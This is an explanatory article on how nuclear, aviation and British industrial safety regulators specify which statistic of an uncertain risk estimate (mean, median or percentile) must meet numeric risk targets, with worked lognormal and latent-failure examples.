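# How safety regulators specify confidence levels for meeting numeric risk targets

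## Numeric risk targets and the uncertainty in the estimate

A numeric risk target is a number that an estimated risk must not exceed. It is usually a yearly frequency or probability of some harm, such as an accident that wrecks a plant or the death of a person who lives beside it. Some targets are binding limits, and others are guidelines that a regulator weighs with other evidence. Safety authorities apply them in nuclear power, aviation, offshore petroleum, chemical plants, dams and crewed spaceflight, mostly to accidents too rare for anyone to measure their frequency by counting them.

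Nuclear engineers were proposing such numbers by the 1960s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts the history in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). American regulators at first worked from deliberately pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and did not quantify the remaining risk. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a criterion that related the frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. In 1973 US regulatory staff suggested that a serious reactor accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. A method for estimating such frequencies for a whole plant became available only in 1975, with a government study of reactor safety. That method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), models the sequences of events that lead to an accident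 and calculates how often they are expected to occur.

Targets also differ in whether they apply to individual or societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a specified person. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses hypothetical people at greatest risk. Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that kill many people. Engineers usually draw it as an F-N curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths against N. A point at N = 10 and F = 10⁻⁴ a year means that an accident killing ten or more people happens once in 10,000 years on average.

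Whatever a target limits, the statement "the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year" is incomplete. Nobody knows the true frequency of a very rare accident, so a careful assessment produces a range of possible values, some more probable than others. A regulator can compare the target with the average of that range, its midpoint or a value near its top, and the choice can change the verdict. The compliance statistic is the feature of the range that has to meet the target.

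Regulators sometimes set a numeric risk target without specifying how to show that it has been met. *Examination of the Use of the Expectation Value of Risk* (Environment Agency, 2001) discusses a British case in which the authorities had set a target for individual risk from radioactive-waste repositories after closure, but had published nothing on how a developer should calculate the risk to compare with it.

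### Chance and lack of knowledge

The frequency of an event is the average number of times it happens per unit of time. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, warn that a plant that loses outside power 0.05 times a year does not lose it at regular 20-year intervals. For a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, the matching interval of 10,000 years is a theoretical construct. The frequency is useful because it gives probabilities for periods that matter to people. At 10⁻⁴ a year, the chance of at least one event in 40 years of operation is 1 − exp(−0.004), or 0.4%.

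A number like this is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in whether and when the event happens, and it would remain even if the assessor knew the frequency exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about what the frequency is. Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pump. There is aleatory uncertainty about how many times the pump will fail in a series of trials, and epistemic uncertainty about its underlying failure rate, which the trials can't establish exactly because a different series could have produced a different count. More data reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty. Siu and colleagues concede that the distinction is partly a modelling decision, because the assessor chooses what to treat as random and what to treat as a fixed unknown.

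A frequency already accounts for aleatory uncertainty, but regulators need a compliance statistic to deal with epistemic uncertainty. The word "average" often causes confusion here because it can refer either to an average over many plants, flights or years or to a mean over the assessor's epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose that a thousand plants operate under a target accident frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. In the first case, the assessor knows that ten old plants have a frequency of 10⁻² a year and that the other 990 have practically no risk. The average over plants is 10⁻⁴. In the second case, all thousand plants share one design, and the assessor sees a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would raise every plant's frequency to 10⁻². Without the flaw, the plants have practically no risk. Each plant's mean frequency over the assessor's uncertainty is also 10⁻⁴.

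Both versions imply the same expected number of accidents across the fleet, one every ten years, but they call for different responses. If the ten bad plants are known, the operator can repair or close them, and the other 990 need nothing. With the shared design, there will most probably be no accidents, but there is a 1% chance of about ten a year. A rule that limits "the average probability" could mean either kind of average, and an assessor who averages over plants has not addressed the flaw that all of them might share.

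### Mean, median, percentile and confidence bound

Once an assessor has expressed epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible frequencies, several statistics can summarise that distribution. The median, or 50th percentile, is the value with half the probability on each side. The assessor judges that the true frequency has a 95% probability of being below the 95th percentile. The mean is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by their probabilities. The mean and median are equal when the distribution is symmetrical. Distributions for rare accidents are seldom symmetrical, because the true frequency might be ten times higher or ten times lower than the estimate, and the higher value raises the mean much more than the lower value reduces it.

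Assessors often describe this shape with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. They state its width as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. With an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is ten times the median and the 5th percentile is one tenth of the median.

Siu and colleagues admit that the mean has no everyday intuitive meaning. They defend it on the practical grounds that it is a single number, is easy to compute, and draws on the whole distribution, whereas the median does not respond to how far the tails stretch. They add that formal theories of decision-making favour the mean under certain conditions. For one plant in one year, the reason is that the probability of an accident, given the assessor's uncertainty, is almost exactly the mean frequency when the possible frequencies are small. Someone who cares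 only about the expected number of accidents needs no other statistic. But a regulator may want assurance that the true frequency is below the target, which the mean does not provide, and the natural statistic for that is a high percentile. The best-known user of the mean is the NRC, whose staff discussed pairing it with the 90th percentile in a guide on changes to power plants but settled on the mean alone.

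Many rules instead call for a "best estimate", a single value meant to be neither optimistic nor pessimistic, often without specifying whether it is a mean or a median. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, shows how much the choice matters. It puts a lognormal distribution around a manufacturer's point estimate of 50 failures per million hours. If 50 is the median, widening the error factor from 3 to 9 raises the mean from 62 to 122. If 50 is the mean, the same change lowers the median from 40 to 20, so most of the probability shifts towards lower failure rates even though the analyst is less certain.

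Britton and colleagues report that aerospace analysts typically hold the mean fixed, often without a strong reason. They recommend holding the median fixed by default. They also compare a proven component with a redundant replacement whose failure rates are less certain, and find that which design looks safer can depend on which central value is held fixed.

Analysts can also build caution into a best estimate by making pessimistic assumptions about doubtful points. Siu and colleagues oppose this, citing the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, which argued in 1991 that a PRA should be realistic and that conservatism should be added when a regulator uses the result. The committee thought that adding caution at both stages invites self-deception or wasted resources. But realism is hard to check where data are thin. Britton and colleagues also want PRA to give the best estimate of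 the risk, but would still have analysts lean to the conservative side in questionable cases.

The word "confidence" can also cause confusion. Frequentist statisticians treat the true failure rate as fixed and calculate an upper confidence bound from data, typically a count of failures. If they repeated the procedure many times, 95% of their 95% bounds would lie at or above the true rate. The 95% is therefore a property of the method, not the probability that the true rate lies below a particular bound.

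A Bayesian percentile does give such a probability, but it expresses the assessor's degree of belief. The assessor starts from a prior distribution, which sums up earlier experience and judgement, and updates it with the data. Two analysts with the same failure record and statistical model will calculate the same confidence bound, but they will get different 95th percentiles if their priors differ.

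Britton and colleagues prefer the Bayesian approach for space hardware because highly reliable parts made in small numbers do not fail often enough to give useful confidence bounds. The problem is worse for a whole plant that has never had the accident in question. If a rule demands "95% confidence" in such a case, the assessor can in practice only supply a percentile of a probability distribution that depends on their prior.

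### One estimate against one target

Take a target of 10⁻⁴ a year and a plant whose estimated accident frequency follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 10. On a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40

and the mean follows from the standard formula for a lognormal distribution:

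mean = median × exp(σ² / 2) = 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.66 = 8.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The plant meets the target of 10⁻⁴ on the median, the mean and the 70th percentile (6.25 × 10⁻⁵). It misses on the 90th percentile (1.8 × 10⁻⁴) and, by a factor of three, on the 95th. About 20% of the probability lies above the target. These results all describe the same state of knowledge about the plant, so a regulator that had set only the number 10⁻⁴ could not say whether the plant complies.

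The table repeats the calculation for a narrower and a wider distribution with the same median.

| Statistic | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 | Error factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 70th percentile | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ (misses) |
| Mean | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ (misses) |
| 90th percentile | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ (misses) | 1.1 × 10⁻³ (misses) |
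| 95th percentile | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ (misses) | 3.0 × 10⁻³ (misses) |
| Probability above the target | 4% | 20% | 33% |

At an error factor of 3, the plant meets the target whether the rule uses the mean or the median. The mean is 1.25 times the median at that error factor, 2.7 times at 10 and about 50 times at 100. It exceeds the target once the error factor passes roughly 13. Under a rule based on the mean, a plant just beyond that point could come into compliance without any physical changes if research narrowed the range and left the median where it was. Under a rule based on the median, such research would not help the operator comply, and greater uncertainty would not count against the operator.

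A regulator that applies its risk target to the mean does not fix a level of confidence, because the mean falls at a higher percentile as uncertainty grows. Some will see this as the chief merit of the mean. At an error factor of 10, the mean is at the 76th percentile, a figure that Siu and colleagues also obtain for a reactor example with the same spread. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the 70th to 80th percentile as the usual region for nuclear assessments. At such moderate uncertainty, a rule based on the mean is laxer than one based on the 90th percentile. At an error factor of 100 it is stricter, because the mean lies above the 90th percentile.

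The mean depends heavily on the upper tail, the part of the distribution that the assessor knows least about. The Environment Agency lists sensitivity to high values among the disadvantages of the mean, which it calls the expectation value. In the running example, values above the target have a total probability of 20% but contribute 70% of the mean. The top 5% alone contribute 40%. An assessor who adjusts the tail slightly, on grounds that nobody can test, therefore changes the compliance figure considerably.

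### Three choices in every rule

Three choices to look for in any regime that sets a numeric target are which statistic is compared with the target, which uncertainties the estimate has to include, and what happens when an estimate misses the target.

Drouin and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty in a PRA by its source. Parameter uncertainty concerns numerical inputs, such as failure rates. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent the plant and its accidents, and completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. The calculated distribution, including its 95th percentile, reliably reflects only parameter uncertainty and any model uncertainties the analyst has explicitly included. Drouin and colleagues would handle the rest outside that calculation, with sensitivity studies that swap one model for another and separate analyses of omitted hazards.

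Even parameter uncertainty is easy to underestimate. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a system with two identical valves in parallel, which fails only if both valves fail. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³, and multiplying the two means gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. But the analyst estimated both probabilities from the same data, so if one valve is worse than expected, the other is too. Accounting for this dependence raises the system's mean failure probability to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is 2.7 times as high. The uncertainty ranges that experts provide may also be too narrow. Britton and colleagues observe that experts asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events.

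That observation changes the result for the easy case in the table. At an error factor of 3, the assessor states a range from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the plant meets the target on every statistic. If those two figures are really the 25th and 75th percentiles, the true error factor is nearly 15 and the mean is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the target. Experience offers little help in detecting such an error. *PRA In Design*, by Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu, reports from a workshop of NASA and NRC risk analysts that comparing very low frequencies with experience is not practical, though analysts could do much more to check intermediate results, such as predicted subsystem failures. It also reports that analysts can be tempted to ignore uncertainties or use makeshift methods that understate them. Requiring the plant to meet the target at a high percentile gives such analysts more reason to understate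 the uncertainty.

The Environment Agency worried that a single expectation value can obscure how much each type of uncertainty contributes to it. The agency's project concluded that regulators would benefit more from seeing the types separately, along with the risk given that particular events occur.

Missing a numeric risk target can lead to anything from a request for more analysis to refusal of a licence. Many schemes set two numbers, so that the consequence depends on which one is missed. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed such pairs, each with an upper limit, beyond which a risk was unacceptable, and a lower goal. For delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant, the limit was 10 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated and the goal was fewer than two. The committee added a cost test to judge whether an operator should reduce risk further.

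British law has a general duty of this sort, to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, under which an owner may stop only when the money, time and trouble of averting the risk would be grossly disproportionate to it. Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, describe the usual result as three regions, with unacceptable risks at the top, broadly acceptable risks at the bottom, and risks that are tolerable only if they are ALARP in between.

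How strict a statistic is in practice depends on these consequences. The plant in the running example misses a target of 10⁻⁴ on the 95th percentile, but if this only leads to a further study, the plant keeps operating. If the regulator had instead made meeting the target on the mean a condition of the licence, the same plant would have passed, at 8.0 × 10⁻⁵. A plant with the same median but a slightly more uncertain estimate, with an error factor of 15, would have had to shut down.

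## Average probability per flight hour in aviation since the 1960s

Under American and European rules, a system failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies to the "average probability per flight hour", which manufacturers calculate by averaging over flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not prescribe a confidence level for the failure rates used in the calculation.

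An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with the American rule, traces the limit to a standard that the British aviation authority applied to Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. It reasoned that such hazards should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

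This was a limit on the total. To check it, engineers had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the authority came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. In its general airworthiness requirements it therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, that results from one or more failures or errors. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

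The 10% share was a rough estimate, and the figure of 100 conditions was an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, every condition would comply, but the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, three times the original budget. In practice, many conditions may be well below the limit, so the total could also be below the budget. The FAA states that its numbers are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

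*Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, puts the accident rate in the 1970s at roughly four per million flight hours, and the rate of system-related accidents at four per 10 million. It presents the target of fewer than one per 10 million as a deliberate improvement, whereas on the FAA's account the target matched the existing record. Both accounts start from accidents counted per hour across many aircraft, which helps explain why the resulting statistic is an average over flight hours.

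### From the 1982 circular to the 2024 rule

The FAA's general criteria for system safety date from 1970. In 1982 the agency issued a circular that attached numbers to the qualitative terms in those criteria, largely following the British requirements. Aircraft were acquiring more systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and the FAA wanted to keep this from raising the probability of an accident. It meant the numbers to supplement engineering judgement.

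The FAA issued a revised circular in 1988, when it and Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities aligned their texts. The Europeans kept a British category called "hazardous", between major and catastrophic, while the FAA only implied this category until 2024. A committee of regulators and manufacturers then drafted much fuller guidance, known as the "Arsenal" version. According to MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, the two earlier circulars had explained the calculation in two ambiguous sentences. European regulators adopted the committee's guidance in 2003, but the FAA did not.

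The FAA brought the American rule up to date in August 2024 with amendment 25-152, which it explains in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Almost every organisation that commented on the draft asked the FAA to match the text of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) more closely, because a manufacturer selling in both markets would otherwise have to satisfy two sets of criteria. The FAA largely agreed. The remaining differences are mostly in wording, such as "fault tolerance" in the American rule where the European one has "redundancy", and the FAA expects none of them to produce a different level of safety.

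The numbers themselves have not changed since Concorde. The permitted probability falls as the consequences get worse:

| Failure condition | Permitted probability | Average probability per flight hour | Allowance for "on the order of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (significant loss of safety margin) | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | Factor of 2 |
| Hazardous (large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries) | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | Factor of 3 |
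| Catastrophic (multiple deaths) | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | Factor of 3 |

"Extremely improbable" is also defined in words, as describing a condition that is not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 9% chance of occurring at least once in that time, and one at 3 × 10⁻⁹, the most that the usual allowance permits, has a 24% chance. No test programme could establish such a rate directly, since a billion hours of testing would be more than ten times this fleet's lifetime flying hours.

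### Calculating the average

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour of a failure condition as the number of times the manufacturer predicts the condition will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total number of hours those aircraft will fly.

Manufacturers calculate the average probability per flight hour in four steps. They estimate the length and profile of an average flight, then work out the probability of a failure condition on one such flight. They repeat this for all the flights in the relevant period and take the average, because the probability can change from flight to flight. Finally, they divide the result by the average flight length in hours.

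The probability changes from flight to flight when a failure can be latent, meaning that nothing detects or announces it when it happens. Suppose an aircraft's flights last 2.5 hours, and losing both its main and backup pumps is catastrophic. The main pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the crew notices at once. The backup pump fails at the same rate, but nobody notices until the next maintenance check, and these happen every 1,000 hours, or 400 flights.

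On any one flight, the main pump fails with probability 10⁻⁶ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The probability that the backup has failed by the end of flight number k since the last check is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × k, which grows to 10⁻³ by the 400th flight. The probability of losing both on flight k is the product, 6.25 × 10⁻¹² × k. Averaged over k from 1 to 400, this comes to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, and dividing by 2.5 hours gives

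5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour,

which is half the limit. The average is also half the value on the last flight before the check, because the risk climbs in a straight line from almost nothing. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* derives the same factor of one half for a single latent failure, and a factor of one third where two failures are both latent over the same period.

Risk on individual flights varies widely around the average. The last flight before a check has 400 times the risk of the first flight after one. On the few flights that depart with a failed backup, one more failure would be catastrophic, and the risk is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

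The 2024 rule limits this concentration of risk. According to the FAA, its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophic accident. Where two failures together are catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show that further fault tolerance is impractical. It must then meet two limits. The risk that remains once the latent failure has happened must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less, and the probability of the latent failure itself must not exceed 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer must still meet 10⁻⁹ per hour for the combination, because those two limits alone would permit 10⁻⁸.

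The backup pump passes, with a latent probability of exactly 1 in 1,000. If mechanics checked it only every 4,000 hours, the design would fail because the latent probability would rise to 4 in 1,000. The average probability would rise to 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which might still be acceptable because it is within a factor of three of the limit.

### The disputed formula

The calculation above follows the method of the Arsenal draft, which European regulators use. It is disputed whether the FAA's current circular contains the same method. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* contends that the agency rewrote the key formula after the public commented on the draft, and left it incoherent. The critic behind the website says he helped write the latest edition of ARP 4761, the industry's main guide to these methods.

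His complaint concerns latent failures. The FAA's written instructions tell manufacturers to calculate the probability for each flight, add up the results and divide by the number of flights. But for a component in an unknown state at take-off, the printed formula divides the probability for a single unspecified flight by the number of flights.

Applying the formula to the backup pump supports the objection. By the last flight before a check, the probability that the backup has failed is 10⁻³, and dividing by 400 gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The true average over the 400 flights is 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times as high. Worse, the formula would give 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ whether mechanics checked the pump every 1,000 hours or every 10,000, because it gives the probability that the pump fails on a given flight, while safety depends on the probability that the pump is in a failed state.

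MathPages illustrates the difference with a latent condition that arises seven times in the life of a fleet. The fleet makes 70 flights one failure away from catastrophe if each occurrence lasts 10 flights, and 70,000 if each lasts 10,000. The risk is a thousand times higher in the second case, although the condition arises equally often. The 2024 rule's limit of 1 in 1,000 supports this reading, since the FAA calculates latency there by multiplying the failure rate by the time the failure can persist.

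MathPages also objects to how the FAA treats failures that matter only in one phase of flight. Suppose a system has a catastrophic failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight, all of it in the first half hour. MathPages divides this by the length of the flight, which gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for an aircraft that makes 10-hour flights and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for one that makes 2-hour flights. It argues that the purpose is to limit deaths per passenger-mile, and the aircraft with shorter flights makes five times as many take-offs over the same distance. The FAA instead divides the probability per flight by one hour. Both aircraft then get 10⁻⁸ and fail, because the agency does not want a long cruise to lower the calculated value of a risk that passengers face at take-off.

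The disagreement over take-off risk is about policy, and the FAA's choice is stricter for any flight longer than an hour. The formula for latent failures looks like a plain mistake. Its practical effect is probably small, because the circular describes one acceptable means of compliance and manufacturers can propose the European calculation instead. Even so, two engineers using the same failure rates could get answers that differ by a factor of 200 if one followed the text and the other followed the formula.

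### Uncertain failure rates

An average over flights accounts for aleatory uncertainty, such as whether a pump fails on a given flight. It does not account for epistemic uncertainty about the failure rates, because the calculation treats each rate as known. If the rate for a pump is wrong, the risk estimate is wrong for every aircraft that carries it, much as the hidden flaw affects every plant in the example of a thousand plants with one design.

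The FAA asks for "estimates of the mature constant failure rates", which exclude early failures and failures from ageing. It wants manufacturers to use service history for the same or similar components where it exists. It does not specify whether the estimate should be a mean, a median or an upper confidence bound.

That omission can determine whether the two pumps comply. Suppose that 10⁻⁶ per hour is the median of a lognormal estimate with an error factor of 10. Multiplying the medians gives the figure already calculated, 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The mean of each failure rate is 2.7 times its median, so if the two estimates are independent, the mean for the combination is 3.6 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds the limit even with the factor-of-three allowance. If the pumps are the same model, a single unknown rate enters the calculation twice, and the mean for the combination is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or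 25 times the limit. Drouin and colleagues demonstrated the same dependence with two valves, but the effect is larger here because the estimates are less certain.

With an error factor of 3, the corresponding means are 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for independent estimates and 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for a shared estimate, and both are acceptable. The missing specification therefore matters little for components with long service records but a great deal for new ones.

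### A factor of three and a duty of caution

The FAA gives manufacturers a tolerance on the calculated probability and a general duty to be cautious, instead of a confidence level. The tolerance comes from the phrase "on the order of", which lets a manufacturer exceed the figure for a remote failure condition by up to a factor of two, and the figures for extremely remote and extremely improbable conditions by up to a factor of three. The FAA may accept a higher factor case by case, on the grounds that many features of the analysis can influence such low probabilities.

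The duty of caution appears in two other paragraphs of the FAA circular. Paragraph 7.6.4 says that component failure data are typically not precise enough for accurate estimates, and calls on manufacturers to account for this "in a conservative way that does not compromise safety". Under paragraph 7.9.1, a manufacturer whose analysis depends on data or assumptions that nobody can validate should build extra conservatism into the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion is insensitive to the uncertainty. The FAA suggests, for example, assuming that every way a component can fail leads to the failure condition under study.

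The paragraph on unvalidated assumptions was a response to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. The board wanted certification engineers to have written guidance and training so that safety assessments of new technology would include a justification for their assumptions and an appropriate level of conservatism.

In the same paragraph, the FAA cites imprecise data as the reason both for the words "on the order of", which relax the limit, and for requiring caution, which has the opposite effect. The two are compatible only if the manufacturer uses cautious inputs before applying the relaxed limit to the result.

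Suppose a calculated result is 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the highest that the standard tolerance permits, with an error factor of 10. If the manufacturer used cautious failure rates throughout, so that 3 × 10⁻⁹ is the 95th percentile, the median is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the mean is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true value then has an 80% probability of being below 10⁻⁹, and the tolerance only offsets some of the caution. If the manufacturer used best estimates, so that 3 × 10⁻⁹ is the median, the mean is 8 × 10⁻⁹ and the true value has a 78% probability of being above 10⁻⁹. The submitted number would be the same in both cases, and only the justification of the inputs would show the difference.

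The FAA also accepts values for some inputs that differ by much more than a factor of three. The circular includes tables of probabilities for weather and flight conditions that manufacturers may use without further justification. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, it lists 10⁻² per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10⁻⁶ from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The two values differ by a factor of 2,500, and the table includes no guidance on which to prefer.

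The FAA has kept the Concorde values because, in its view, fail-safe design combined with qualitative and quantitative guidance has achieved acceptable safety in service. By this argument, the limit has worked in combination with the usual data and tolerances, so nobody needs to know which percentile 10⁻⁹ represents. The argument is reasonable for systems that resemble earlier ones, but it is much weaker for a new technology whose failure data may err in a different direction or by a different amount.

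If a manufacturer uses extra conservatism to make up for missing data on a new system, the FAA allows it to collect the data once the aircraft is in service and use them, for example, to lengthen the interval between checks. The agency also treats the imprecision of the calculations as grounds for minor adjustments to required maintenance intervals and for exceptional short-term extensions.

### Failures and errors outside the calculation

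The FAA can do without a stated confidence level because it has several other requirements. The most important is that no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability. A manufacturer has to assume that a part fails and show that the aircraft survives, even if it can show that the part fails only once in a trillion hours.

The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This guards against the largest error in calculations like the one for the pumps, which multiply two small probabilities on the assumption that nothing disables both components at once. A fire, a shared power supply or a maintenance mistake could disable both, so manufacturers have to study these common causes separately.

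The exceptions are narrow. The FAA may excuse a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude simply would not occur, but it forbids using probabilistic methods to make that judgement. It may also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in combination with operating or environmental conditions that are extremely remote, and it considers other justified cases individually. When the FAA drafted a companion rule in 2022 on how system failures affect the aircraft's structure, Bombardier, Airbus and the Canadian regulator argued for excluding single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing disagreed. The FAA kept single failures in the rule regardless of probability because, it said, excluding them would reduce safety.

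A calculation that meets the 10⁻⁹ target does not establish compliance if experience indicates that the catastrophic failure condition can occur. For very simple and conventional installations, the FAA may accept engineering judgement without a calculation.

Unlike wear, a software error is present in every copy from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The FAA reserves its probability figures for hazards that it calls "statistically controllable" and relies on development assurance for design and software errors. In development assurance, engineers systematically check that the requirements are complete and correct and that the finished system meets them. The process must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences. For software, the agency recognises an industry standard called DO-178.

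The FAA defines development assurance as work that substantiates "to an adequate level of confidence" that engineers have found and corrected the errors, but it does not express that level as a percentage. Exhaustive testing could show whether errors remain in a simple system, but in a complex one engineers cannot determine all the possible states, or would need too many tests to cover them. The development assurance process does not produce a software failure rate that a manufacturer could add to the rates for pumps and valves.

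The FAA also leaves pilots' mistakes out of the calculation, because it does not consider it feasible to assign them probabilities. Where a design depends on the crew, the manufacturer has to verify that the aircraft gives a warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and in complex situations may have to confirm their opinion in a simulator or in flight. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may treat the corrective action as successful, which in effect gives the crew a failure probability of zero.

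An aircraft can meet the target in the safety analysis because of a wrong assumption about pilots. Suppose a malfunction occurs at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The manufacturer assumes that crews will always recover, so it classifies the malfunction as major and passes, since the limit for a major condition is 10⁻⁵. If one crew in a hundred fails to recover, the malfunction causes crashes at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, 50 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Using the 95th percentile failure rate for every component would not have revealed the problem, because the calculation did not include the probability that a crew fails to recover.

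Assumptions about pilots came under close scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) reviews how the many resulting investigations and recommendations affected human factors. An industry working group wrote the review and submitted it to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. The FAA says its new circular emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times to them because of a 2020 act of Congress on aircraft certification. Manufacturers must now state their assumptions about the crew more clearly, but the FAA still does not ask them for the probability that those assumptions are wrong.

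## Cautious best estimates in British regulation since 1978

British safety regulators publish numeric limits on risk but do not specify which statistic of an uncertain estimate must meet them. The closest they come to a rule is the "cautious best estimate", which HSE uses when advising on building near chemical plants. Its analysts make realistic assumptions where they can justify them and otherwise choose assumptions that are likely to overestimate the risk.

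HSE's main figures are these:

| Criterion | Figure per year | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Death |
| Upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Death |
| Upper limit for a major industrial accident | 1 in 5,000 | 50 or more deaths |
| HSE advises against most new housing above | 10 in a million | A dangerous dose or worse |
| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million | Death |

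### From Canvey Island to the tolerability limits

The limit on major accidents derives from a judgement about Canvey Island, an industrial area at the mouth of the Thames. HSE published reports in 1978 and 1981 on existing and proposed plants there, and presented evidence on individual and societal risk to two public inquiries. Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood, in *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT*, credit this approach with avoiding sterile arguments about the worst possible accident. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE later based its general criterion on that judgement, setting it at 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 50 or more people.

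The limit's origin complicates the choice of statistic, because ministers tolerated a calculated figure that included whatever caution the analysts had built into it. If the analysts had overestimated the risk by a factor of three, an operator who compared an unbiased estimate with the same limit would be allowed three times the risk that ministers had actually accepted.

The limits for individuals come from nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk for the public and Parliament to discuss. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after an inquiry into a station at Hinkley Point. In HSE's sense, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust that it is properly controlled,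 but still expect the operator to keep reducing it. An acceptable risk is one they would take more or less as it is.

In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE extended the framework to other industries, from chemical works to offshore platforms. It kept 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest risk of death that any substantial group of workers should face for a large part of their working lives. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", it kept a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. It chose 1 in a million a year as the broadly acceptable level because this is very small compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

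HSE calls these criteria "merely guidelines". It says that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite" because they were derived for the activities that are hardest to control, and because activities that expose individuals to such high risks also provoke wider public concern, which often matters more to the decision. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), and 1 in 21,438 in construction. These are averages, so a small group of workers could still face a risk close to the limit.

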